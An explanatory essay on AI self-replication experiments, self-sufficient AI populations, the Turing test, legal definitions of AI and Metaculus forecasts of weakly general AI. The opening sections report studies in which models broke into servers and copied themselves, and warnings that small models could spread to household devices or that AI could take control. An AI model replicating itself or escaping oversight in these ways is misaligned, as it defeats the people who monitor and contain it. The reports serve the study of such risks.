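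Uuk and colleagues, who graded studies published up to mid-2025, rated the second Fudan paper as weak evidence that AI can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that it can't. Under their rules, opposite findings of equal strength make the question "speculative". They also describe the two studies as complementary, since one tests depth and the other breadth. This description is more useful, because a single grade for "autonomous replication" makes a disagreement about definitions look like a conflict of evidence.

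Some forecasters use a proxy instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can finish half the time. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), autonomous replication would need a length of weeks, while GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Two 40-hour weeks are 35 times as long, or just over five doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the average since 2019 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models would reach two weeks around August 2028. At one every four months, the rate Palisade cites, they would reach it in spring 2027. But the Fudan systems had made running copies long before any model came near this threshold, so the proxy can only be meant for stronger senses of "replication". Even for those, it omits abilities that software tasks don't test, such as passing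 a bank's identity checks.

### Results from 2026

In Palisade's paper, published in May 2026, models weren't given access to the destination machine and had to break into it before they could leave a working copy there. According to Palisade's summary, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen did so in 6–19%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 copied Qwen rather than themselves, and succeeded in 81% and 33% of attempts respectively.

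Under the Fudan definition, the highest-scoring result in the study therefore does not count as self-replication. Claude acted more like von Neumann's constructor, which can build machines other than itself. The copies it left could repeat the process, but with Qwen's abilities instead of Claude's.

Euronews (2026) described the work as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication, 17 months after the Fudan team had announced its own first. Both descriptions are fair if the later milestone includes breaking into the new machine and the earlier one does not. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, agreed that this was probably the first time a model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server. He added that ordinary malware has spread copies of itself for decades. He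 also said that the researchers had planted the weaknesses, and that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. He knew of no case of AI self-replication outside a laboratory.

His point about size is a reason to watch small models. In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of its own. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that lacked some of the usual security steps, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish. Anthropic thought small models might be only months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Data centres can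 cut off a customer, but nobody can inspect every household device, so replication on these devices would matter more for persistence than a higher score on a laboratory server.

Another 2026 experiment shows how differently nearly the same word can be used. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere as "self-sustaining" and "self-sufficient" because it runs its AI model on the computers it infects. Unlike the Fudan systems, it has to obtain its own computing power, but it still depends on machines that people build, power and repair.

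### A population that needs nobody

In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a far more demanding standard of self-sufficiency as a milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), partly out of impatience with arguments about whether AGI had arrived. A "completely self-sufficient AI population" is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs might begin by making their software more efficient, to fit more copies onto existing chips, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make new chips and build power stations.

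Freitas and Merkle counted all the factories in the United States, together with their workers, as a self-replicating system. Cotra in effect removes the workers and asks whether the rest would keep going, which requires full closure.

The milestone depends on adoption as well as capability. If AI could run the power stations but people still ran them, the AIs might not survive without those people, and the milestone would remain unmet. Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects AI and chip companies to automate their own work as fast as they can, with adoption no more than a couple of years behind ability, whereas factories took decades to make good use of electricity. Such fast adoption is plausible for AI companies, but less so for the mines and suppliers further back in the chain, which have less incentive to automate.

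Nobody can settle the question by experiment, because it is about what would happen if everyone were dead. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs and it is unclear whether the system could keep running without them. A forecasting site would need a substitute criterion that judges could check.

Cotra thought it more likely than not that an AI population that doesn't need humans would exist within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee agree on what the milestone means, so their forecasts differ because of their views of the world. Lee thinks robots lack the touch and durability of human hands. He recalled a pavement delivery robot that had seemed ready to spread everywhere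 six years earlier and still hadn't. He also doubts that textbooks contain what technicians in a chip factory know. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that the profits from making chips will pay for the training. She also thinks AI might reach the milestone through tiny self-copying biological machines, which would bring back the replicators that Drexler had tried to remove from nanotechnology.

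Both accept that weaker versions would come earlier, and Cotra thinks those will probably matter more for policy. One is based on how many people an AI population would still need if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough, while Lee guessed tens of millions, because someone has to be physically present at each mine and telephone pole. That number could fall for years before it reached zero. Cotra also warns that an AI system could take control while it still depended on people, so governments shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency before they act.

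## Artificial intelligence: tests passed and definitions rewritten

People usually describe artificial intelligence (AI) as the effort to make machines do what humans need intelligence to do. This description doesn't specify the tasks, and people have changed their minds about which ones count as machines have managed more of them. Researchers long hoped a conversation test would settle the matter, and governments have more recently tried to settle it with legal definitions. AI systems have now passed the test in its usual form, and official EU guidance excludes some kinds of program that researchers once celebrated as AI.

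### An aim and a forecast

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for money for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals in one summer.

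If "now" means 1955, the problems form a fixed list that machines can work through. If it means whatever year the reader is in, each problem drops off the list as soon as a machine solves it, so no solved problem ever counts as AI.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think and tried to answer without defining the word. He refused to rely on how people ordinarily use "think", because that would amount to an opinion poll, and proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

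Turing's criterion therefore compares the machine's success rate with the man's. If the man fools interrogators in 40% of games, the machine has to fool them in 40% too. In most later versions, which are simpler, a person and a machine both claim to be human, and a machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about half the time.

Turing liked written questions because they can cover almost any field. His samples include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet and an addition sum. The respondent takes about 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Turing didn't comment on the mistake, but he wrote that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would quickly expose a man pretending to be a machine. He also accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly at the game.

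He then predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questions. He also made a prediction that only an opinion poll could check, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

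The 70% figure was Turing's prediction of how far computers would have progressed by about 2000. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about AI systems that imitate particular people, points out that it isn't a pass mark. But it was the only number in Turing's paper that anyone could test against, and contest organisers counted a machine as passing if judges were wrong at least 30% of the time.

### How 30% became the pass mark

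The best-known contest was the Loebner Prize, which the American businessman Hugh Loebner funded from 1991. Judges chatted by text with people and programs, and the most humanlike program won a small prize each year, however unconvincing it was. Loebner also promised larger prizes for programs that judges could not tell from people, but nobody won them. The contest last ran in 2019. Its annual prize encouraged programmers to use jokes, changes of subject and deliberate typing mistakes, because these tricks are much easier to program than the ability to understand a question. When the University of Reading hosted the contest in 2008, the best program fooled three of the twelve judges, one short of the 30% mark.

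Six years later the University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test "for the very first time". The event took place at the Royal Society in London. According to the organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, 30 judges, 30 hidden people and five programs took part in 150 tests, and in each one a judge questioned a person and a program side by side. Eugene fooled 10 of the 30 judges. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, said this beat "Turing's 30% criterion".

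Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) gives the pass mark as more than 30%, so Eugene would have failed if it had fooled one judge fewer. The organisers were also fairly generous about what counted as fooling someone. Warwick and Shah, in *Can machines think?*, describe judges as fooled when they could not say for certain which was the machine. Eugene claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which critics saw as a way of excusing its odd answers. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, rejected the claim of a pass.

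### The three-party study

Jones and Bergen (2026) reported a much stronger result in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose first findings appeared in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness. In each round the interrogator exchanged messages with a human witness and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was human.

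The three-party test is harder for a machine than the two-party version, in which people talk to a single partner and decide whether it is human, because the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person. Jones and Bergen note that in earlier three-party tests people spotted older language models more than 90% of the time.

Some of the AI systems got only background about the study and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a *persona prompt*, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules and matches keywords. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human.

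| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | All 1,023 games | Over 30%? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | No | No |

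ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of the 30% mark among the Prolific workers, which shows how low that mark was. Jones and Bergen used 50% instead. Because Eugene had already passed 30%, this might look like a new, stricter standard, but it restored Turing's original one, which was a comparison with people. GPT-4.5 and Llama met that standard, but only with the persona prompt.

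Strictly, an AI system "passed" here if its score was not significantly below 50%. Llama's 45% among undergraduates qualifies because 108 games are too few to rule out a true rate of 50%. A study could therefore produce passes just because it was small or its judges guessed at random. Jones and Bergen addressed the guessing problem by including ELIZA, which the judges did detect. GPT-4.5 scored well above 50% in both groups, so its pass doesn't depend on this weak definition.

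GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is also rather strange, because a perfect imitation of a person should win only half the time. If the interrogators had reversed every verdict, they would have been right in 73% of those games. Jones and Bergen explain that people compare each witness with their own idea of what humans and AI systems are like, and a machine can fit that idea of a human better than a real person does. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

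### Whether a pass shows intelligence

The five-minute games were short, typically with only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time seems to have helped people identify ELIZA as a machine, but not the language models. Nobody has shown that the models could pass as human for several hours, and forecasters have written longer and stricter versions of the test into their questions.

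Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. They also had the model write its own prompt, so that the researchers' skill at inventing a character wouldn't affect the result. ChatGPT 5.2 passed, with judges identifying the human correctly in 17 games and wrongly in 16, and three games undecided. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, though judges asked only about five questions on average.

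With only 36 games, this is weak evidence that people can't tell ChatGPT from a person. Judges could have been right in 23 games and wrong in 13, and ChatGPT would still have passed by the same statistical test. The study does give good evidence of where judges go wrong. They often took slang and missing punctuation as signs of a person, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions about personal experience worked somewhat better.

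Poor judging seems to explain a good deal of the San Diego result as well. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. The human judges in those games had been right 55% of the time, compared with 89% for GPTZero, a commercial detector, and 78% for the language model Claude Opus 4.6. So the conversations contained enough evidence to tell most of the machines from the people, and the human judges missed it. The comparison favours the software, though, because it came out after the models it was judging and may have learned from their output.

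Turing's forecast was about an *average* interrogator, so a good detector doesn't contradict it, but it does count against the stronger claim that the machines' conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Training might also help people spot machines. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most successful interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few people tried either. Knowing a lot about language models made no consistent difference.

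All these passes were in text-only tests. Turing used typed messages so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator, and voices still help. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

The most serious objection to Turing's game is that it measures imitation rather than intelligence. Turing replied that people have no better evidence of each other's intelligence, so if a machine's conversation matched a person's in every field, it would be arbitrary to call only the person intelligent. In the early 1980s, philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block answered that a machine could produce the right words without understanding them. Segersven and Henttonen think this underrates how much a speaker must know to converse fluently within a particular community. They mention a test among rock climbers in which a language model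 got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Jones and Bergen's own data also support the objection. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without making the model more intelligent. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Only 12% of interrogators asked the sort of question about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had in mind, while most made small talk. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were usually right, so the test can penalise a machine for knowing too much. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems. They also argue that tricks alone can't explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with.

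### The AI effect

Many people stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the *AI effect*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence, roughly, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

Chess is the usual example. Turing included a chess problem among his sample questions, and early researchers thought the game was a good way to study thought. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. Many people decided that this was only calculation. Phones can now run chess programs that would beat any human, and hardly anybody considers this evidence of intelligence.

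The charge that people moved the goalposts has some force, because one common reason for changing the definition of intelligence was that everybody could see how Deep Blue worked. Shah and Warwick (2010) relay the complaint that it is absurd to deny that something is intelligent merely because people understand how it works. Nobody would have accepted that reason at the start, because McCarthy and colleagues began from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If a precise description disqualified a machine from being intelligent, the project would have been impossible by definition.

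The other explanation is that chess was a poor proxy for general intelligence. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation, learn a new game or find its way home. It was natural to suppose that a machine would need such general abilities to play chess well, because people who play well have them. If asked in 1950 whether a machine that could only play chess would count as generally intelligent, most people would surely have said no. Turing would have had a clear reason to say no, since his imitation game lets the interrogator ask about almost anything.

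The two sides are mostly arguing about different labels, "general intelligence" and "AI". It was reasonable to conclude after 1997 that winning at chess does not show general intelligence, since the reason for thinking so would have been just as valid before then. It was much less reasonable to conclude that chess programs aren't AI, because in 1955 playing chess well was the kind of problem people considered reserved for humans.

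The Turing test is a harder case because it was meant to test intelligence in general. Critics such as Searle and Block objected to it decades before any machine did well, so they can reject the recent results without changing their standards. Someone who accepted a five-minute chat as proof of intelligence until 2025, and then asked for an hour, has more to explain. That person could fairly point to the persona prompt, since few people had expected a change of persona alone to double a machine's score.

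### A definition for governments

Laws need a fixed definition of "AI", though its everyday meaning can shift without much harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted one in its AI principles in May 2019. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues goals set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. Member countries revised the definition in 2023, partly because of generative AI such as ChatGPT and partly to encourage the EU and Japan to use the same wording.

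| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Admits systems that pick up goals during training |
| The system "makes" its outputs | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Requires a step of inference between input and output |
| Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Names the text and images of generative AI |
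| "real or virtual" environments | "physical or virtual" environments | Nothing, except that virtual environments also count as real |
| Varying autonomy | Varying autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Mentions systems that keep learning in use, without requiring it |

Removing "human-defined" from the description of objectives widens the definition most. A chatbot gets its goals partly by imitating human writing and partly from people's ratings of its answers, rather than from direct programming, so a lawyer could have argued that they weren't "human-defined". Adding "content" to the list of outputs made less difference, because the OECD already regards text and pictures as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision.

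The word "infers" in the OECD's 2023 definition of AI might exclude some systems. An old-fashioned thermostat that switches the heating on when a room falls below 19°C fits the 2019 wording quite well, because it has a goal that a human set and makes decisions that affect a real room. Whether it fits the 2023 wording depends on whether comparing two temperatures counts as inference. The OECD's explanation doesn't really exclude it, since it describes inference as processing an input through "one or more models and underlying algorithms" and allows rules as well as data.

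### What the EU leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adopted most of the OECD's 2023 wording. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches, and critics complained that the list would cover a great deal of ordinary software. The final Act has no such list. A passage in its preamble, reproduced on the Commission's *Recital 12* page, says that the definition should stay close to the work of international organisations and distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems". The passage also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as a thermostat.

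The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. Four days later the European Commission issued draft guidance on how to read it, and it adopted the final text in July. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats some degree of autonomy and the ability to infer as necessary, while learning after release is optional. Spam filters count, because they learn from emails that people have labelled. So do early medical programs that reason from rules supplied by doctors. The Commission leaves out four groups:

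- *Mathematical optimisation.* This covers software that speeds up well-established calculations, even if it uses machine learning to do so. One example is a model that approximates the behaviour of clouds within a weather simulation.
- *Basic data processing.* Spreadsheets, databases and sales charts present or sort information without learning or reasoning.
- *Classical heuristics.* These are rules of thumb for finding a good answer quickly. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by a fixed formula.
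- *Simple prediction.* A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average doesn't count.

The chess example describes roughly how Deep Blue worked, although its engineers also tuned its scoring on grandmasters' games. A modern program that learned chess by playing against itself would be AI under the same guidance, because the Commission counts learning from experience. Two programs could therefore play the same moves on the same phone, and only one would count as AI. The rule is coherent if its purpose is to regulate software whose behaviour its makers did not write themselves. But the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, and looking ahead through chess moves is a search method.

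The Commission also suggests that software may count as basic data processing rather than AI if its method has been "used in consolidated manner for many years". This puts something like the AI effect into official guidance. There is a practical case for it, because regulators and customers already understand old methods and lawmakers were mostly worried about new ones, but old methods can still cause harm.

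This could matter in lending. Many banks estimate whether a borrower will repay by using logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The bank's software learns from past loans how much weight to give income, debts and so on, much as a spam filter learns from labelled emails. Yet the Commission names logistic regression among the traditional methods in its first excluded group. It's unclear whether it meant to exclude every use of the method or only its use in speeding up other calculations. Under the Act, AI that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, so a bank that uses logistic regression for this would have extra duties towards loan applicants only if that use isn't excluded.

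The Commission could set a threshold for nanomaterials, 50% of particles, and leave laboratories to measure it. It has no such measure for inference, and it says that no automatic test or complete list is possible. The law firm Reed Smith complained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that organisations still can't assess their position with legal certainty. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* adds that the Commission plans to update the guidance as new cases come up.

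Uncertainty about whether software counts as AI matters little in most cases, because the Commission expects the Act to impose no duties on the vast majority of AI systems. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a 2026 amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so a bank that doesn't know whether its scoring software is AI has more time to find out.

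## A forecasting question about "weakly general AI"

A forecasting site can define AI for a single question, whereas the European Commission's definition has to cover every product on the market. About 1,800 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its author, listed as Anthony, opened it on 18 January 2020, when expert forecasts of general AI ran from 2040 to well past 2100. He hoped to narrow that range by asking about four specific tests. By early 2026 commentators were saying AI had passed three of the four, but the forecast date had moved later.

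### Four tests and one system

An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defined AGI as a single software system that could do four things, each of them easy for a typical graduate:

- *Conversation.* It must reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, one of the larger prizes that no program ever won.
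- *Language.* It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande collection, or on a comparable set where people score 90% or more. A typical problem is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The system has to work out what "it" is. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.
- *Mathematics.* It must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American university entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
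- *A video game.* It must learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, using only the picture and the standard controls. It has to explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system also has to be "unified", meaning it should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing. Anthony wanted to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test.

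The question is settled when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later.

The question's title changed within its first three years. By January 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) reposted the question, "weakly general AI" had replaced "Artificial General Intelligence". The text that circulated that March as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) kept the same four tests as the early version but defined an "AI system" instead of "an artificial general intelligence".

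The most likely reason for the new title is that the old one overstated what the question measured. Anthony had said from the start that he was setting "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question on the site, and readers complained that people quoted the forecast as if it were about machines that could match humans at everything. Metaculus also had a second, harder question, now called "general AI", and the two needed different names. The revision seems fair. Most people in 2020 would have agreed that a system could pass these four tests and still fall well short of AGI, and the change did not disadvantage anyone who had based their forecast on the tests.

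### Three passes by three models

In a post on 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he returned to the subject in March, citing a list by Stefan Schubert that named the models.

| Test | Model credited | What the fine print leaves open |
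|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | It passed in five-minute chats, and only when told to play a character |
| Winograd-type language test | GPT-3 | OpenAI's own scores for it were just under 90% on the original problems and below 80% on WinoGrande |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | OpenAI has not published how many SAT exams were in its training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | None | Nobody had shown a general-purpose model doing it |

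Crediting GPT-3 with passing the language test looks too generous, although later models are much better at such problems. The report of Mollick's post also describes the SAT criterion as about 75% accuracy. That is different from the 75th percentile, which means doing better than three-quarters of the students.

The larger difficulty is that the list names three models, while the question requires a single one. A newer model could very probably pass these three tests, so this requirement may be close to a formality. But somebody still has to run the tests on one system and publish the results, or its developers have to vouch that it can pass them.

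### Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls, and nearly every mistake is fatal. Programs that learn by trial and error find the game hard because points come only after a long run of correct moves, so early attempts give them almost nothing to learn from.

Forecasters had already considered the game by itself in Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge* (2017), which closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. Later in 2018, as GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* reports, the best version of OpenAI's system found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them. But it had practised for far longer than 100 hours, and it couldn't hold a conversation or answer an SAT problem. AI was therefore good at the game before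 any system met Anthony's conditions.

Some people thought those conditions had become a technicality. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger's test of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen, calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020. GPT-3 came out that year, as did Agent57, a DeepMind program that played dozens of Atari games well. The blogger built a simpler platform game for Operator and was impressed that it corrected its mistakes and tried new strategies, but it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, which a player of the real game needs to handle. The blogger may well be right about the spirit of the question, but forecasters had agreed that it would be resolved according to its wording.

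In September 2026 a video appeared of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, playing Montezuma's Revenge. Whether such a video settles the question depends on how the model was playing, as another run from that month shows. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had the model finish Portal, a 3D puzzle game. The software paused the game while the model thought, so about two hours of play took 24 hours. The model received screenshots and information about its character's position. CozyBlaze said people shouldn't treat the run as a benchmark.

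A similar set-up for Montezuma's Revenge would raise several doubts:

- *Time.* The limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, so pauses are probably allowed. Even with pauses included, the Portal run would fit. Pausing does remove the need for quick reactions, though, which is part of what makes the game hard for people.
- *Information.* Giving the model its character's position would break the rule that it may use only the picture.
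- *Prior knowledge.* The model has almost certainly read walkthroughs of a game this old. Anthony limited prior exposure to SAT exams but set no such limit for the game, so the wording seems to allow it, even though a player with a map in its memory isn't doing much exploring.
- *The other tests.* The same model has to pass those too.

Most of these problems are easy to fix. Somebody could withhold the position data, count the rooms and hours, and give the same model the language and mathematics tests. The exception is the limit on SAT exams, because only OpenAI can say what it trained the model on, and it may well have used more than nine. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the company's claim that the AGI era had begun, but that claim does not establish whether the model passes these four tests.

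Metaculus had apparently not settled the question by early November. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks well-known predictions, listed it as pending on 4 September and was still collecting evidence on it two months later. If Anthony and two experts eventually accept a demonstration from September, the official date will still be in September.

### Why the date moved later

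The Metaculus median for weakly general AI is the date by which forecasters collectively see an even chance of its arrival. Manifold's play-money betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* quoted a median of 18 October 2025 some time before the end of that year. The median was 19 April 2027 by August 2025 and 17 October 2027 around the start of November. It was 23 June 2028 in about June 2026, then fell back to 3 September 2027 in July, before anyone outside OpenAI had used GPT-6 Astra. Mollick noted in March that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

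Part of this drift is expected whenever a forecast event fails to occur. In the August 2025 forecast, the chance of arrival was 25% by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Once January had passed without the question resolving, the first 25% was ruled out. The median then moves to the date when the old forecast reached 62.5%, halfway through the remaining 75%. If the probability between April 2027 and June 2030 is spread evenly, that date is in late 2028. The median in June 2026 was somewhat earlier, so the move to a later date does not show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

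Requiring several things at once also pushes the date back. Suppose that AI has a 90% chance of passing each of the four tests by some date. If the chances are independent, the chance of passing all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

The four conditions aren't independent, since a better model is likely to do better on all of them. If each has a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 90% with perfect overlap and 60% with the least possible overlap. If the unified-system rule and the limit on SAT exams count as two further conditions, also at 90%, and all six are independent, the chance is 53%. People who find each condition nearly certain can easily miss how much lower the chance of meeting them all can be.

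The same arithmetic shows how the forecast date could move later while AI was passing tests. If the chance of passing each of three tests rises from 90% to 100%, but the chance for Montezuma's Revenge falls from 90% to 60%, the chance of passing all four falls from 66% to 60%.

The forecast depends partly on how much people care about the tests. The chance that a model meets the Montezuma's Revenge requirement could fall because developers lost interest in the game. Atari games were a major research benchmark when Anthony wrote the question, but after ChatGPT the leading companies concentrated on language, programming and office work, and none of them makes money from the game. The SAT limit has a similar problem, because a forecasting question gives AI companies little reason to keep SAT exams out of a model's training or to reveal what they trained on. If there is an 80% chance that a capable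 model exists by some date, and a 50% chance that someone has properly tested it by then if it does, the chance that the question has been settled is 40%.

Many forecasters may also have answered the question's title instead of its text. Metaculus users can list and vote on factors that might change the date. Late in 2025, the most prominent factors on Anthony's question included a war over Taiwan, export controls on chips, and an AI being admitted to an art school in Vienna. None was about whether anyone would test a model on an Atari game. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) likewise linked the question to Anthropic's warning that it was close to AI that improves itself, which does not directly affect the four tests. Such news is relevant to general AI as most people understand it. Someone who pictures a machine that can do any job will give a late date, however many of the tests a chatbot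 has passed.

Other readers have the opposite complaint. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accused prediction markets and Metaculus of "gaming resolution criteria" at their users' expense. He wants an answer to the question he had in mind, but a site that follows the question's exact wording may answer a different one. Since the median combines forecasts based on the wording with forecasts based on the intended question, nobody can tell how much of a change comes from each.

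### The stricter question

The harder Metaculus question is when the first "general AI" system will arrive. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its wording.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the Loebner silver type | Two hours, with images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on a Winograd-type test | 90% on average across questions from many academic fields |
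| Problem solving | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Remaining test | Montezuma's Revenge | A robot assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent |
| Who can do it | A typical graduate, easily | At least some people |

This question has also changed. The original required at least 75% in every academic subject as well as an average of 90%. That was still the rule in early 2025, when the blog post *Forecasting AGI* compared the available forecasts. By 26 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, only the average requirement remained. The question set covers 57 subjects, so a system could now pass with 91% in 56 of them and 34% in the last, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. There may be a good reason for the change, since tests like this contain some errors in their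 answer keys, and enough errors in one subject could cause a system that knew the material perfectly to fail. But that reason would have applied from the beginning, and the change made the milestone easier while models were approaching it. Metaculus also discourages changing a question after forecasting has opened.

The median was about mid-2030 in early 2025, June 2033 late that year and February 2033 around June 2026. In July the median on Metaculus moved more than two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. The date for weakly general AI moved almost ten months earlier at the same time. Forecasters could partly be reacting to the general mood about AI, because the two questions share only a Turing test. But better models would also bring most of the other tests closer.

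Critics think this question is too hard in one way and too easy in another. *Forecasting AGI* argues that a system might do all intellectual work before any robot can build the car, or pass every test without being able to replace remote workers, so it treats the question as only a rough proxy for AGI. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76% chance that its creator wouldn't be comfortable calling the system that met the question's criteria AGI, though only seven people had traded.

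### A prize that nobody could award

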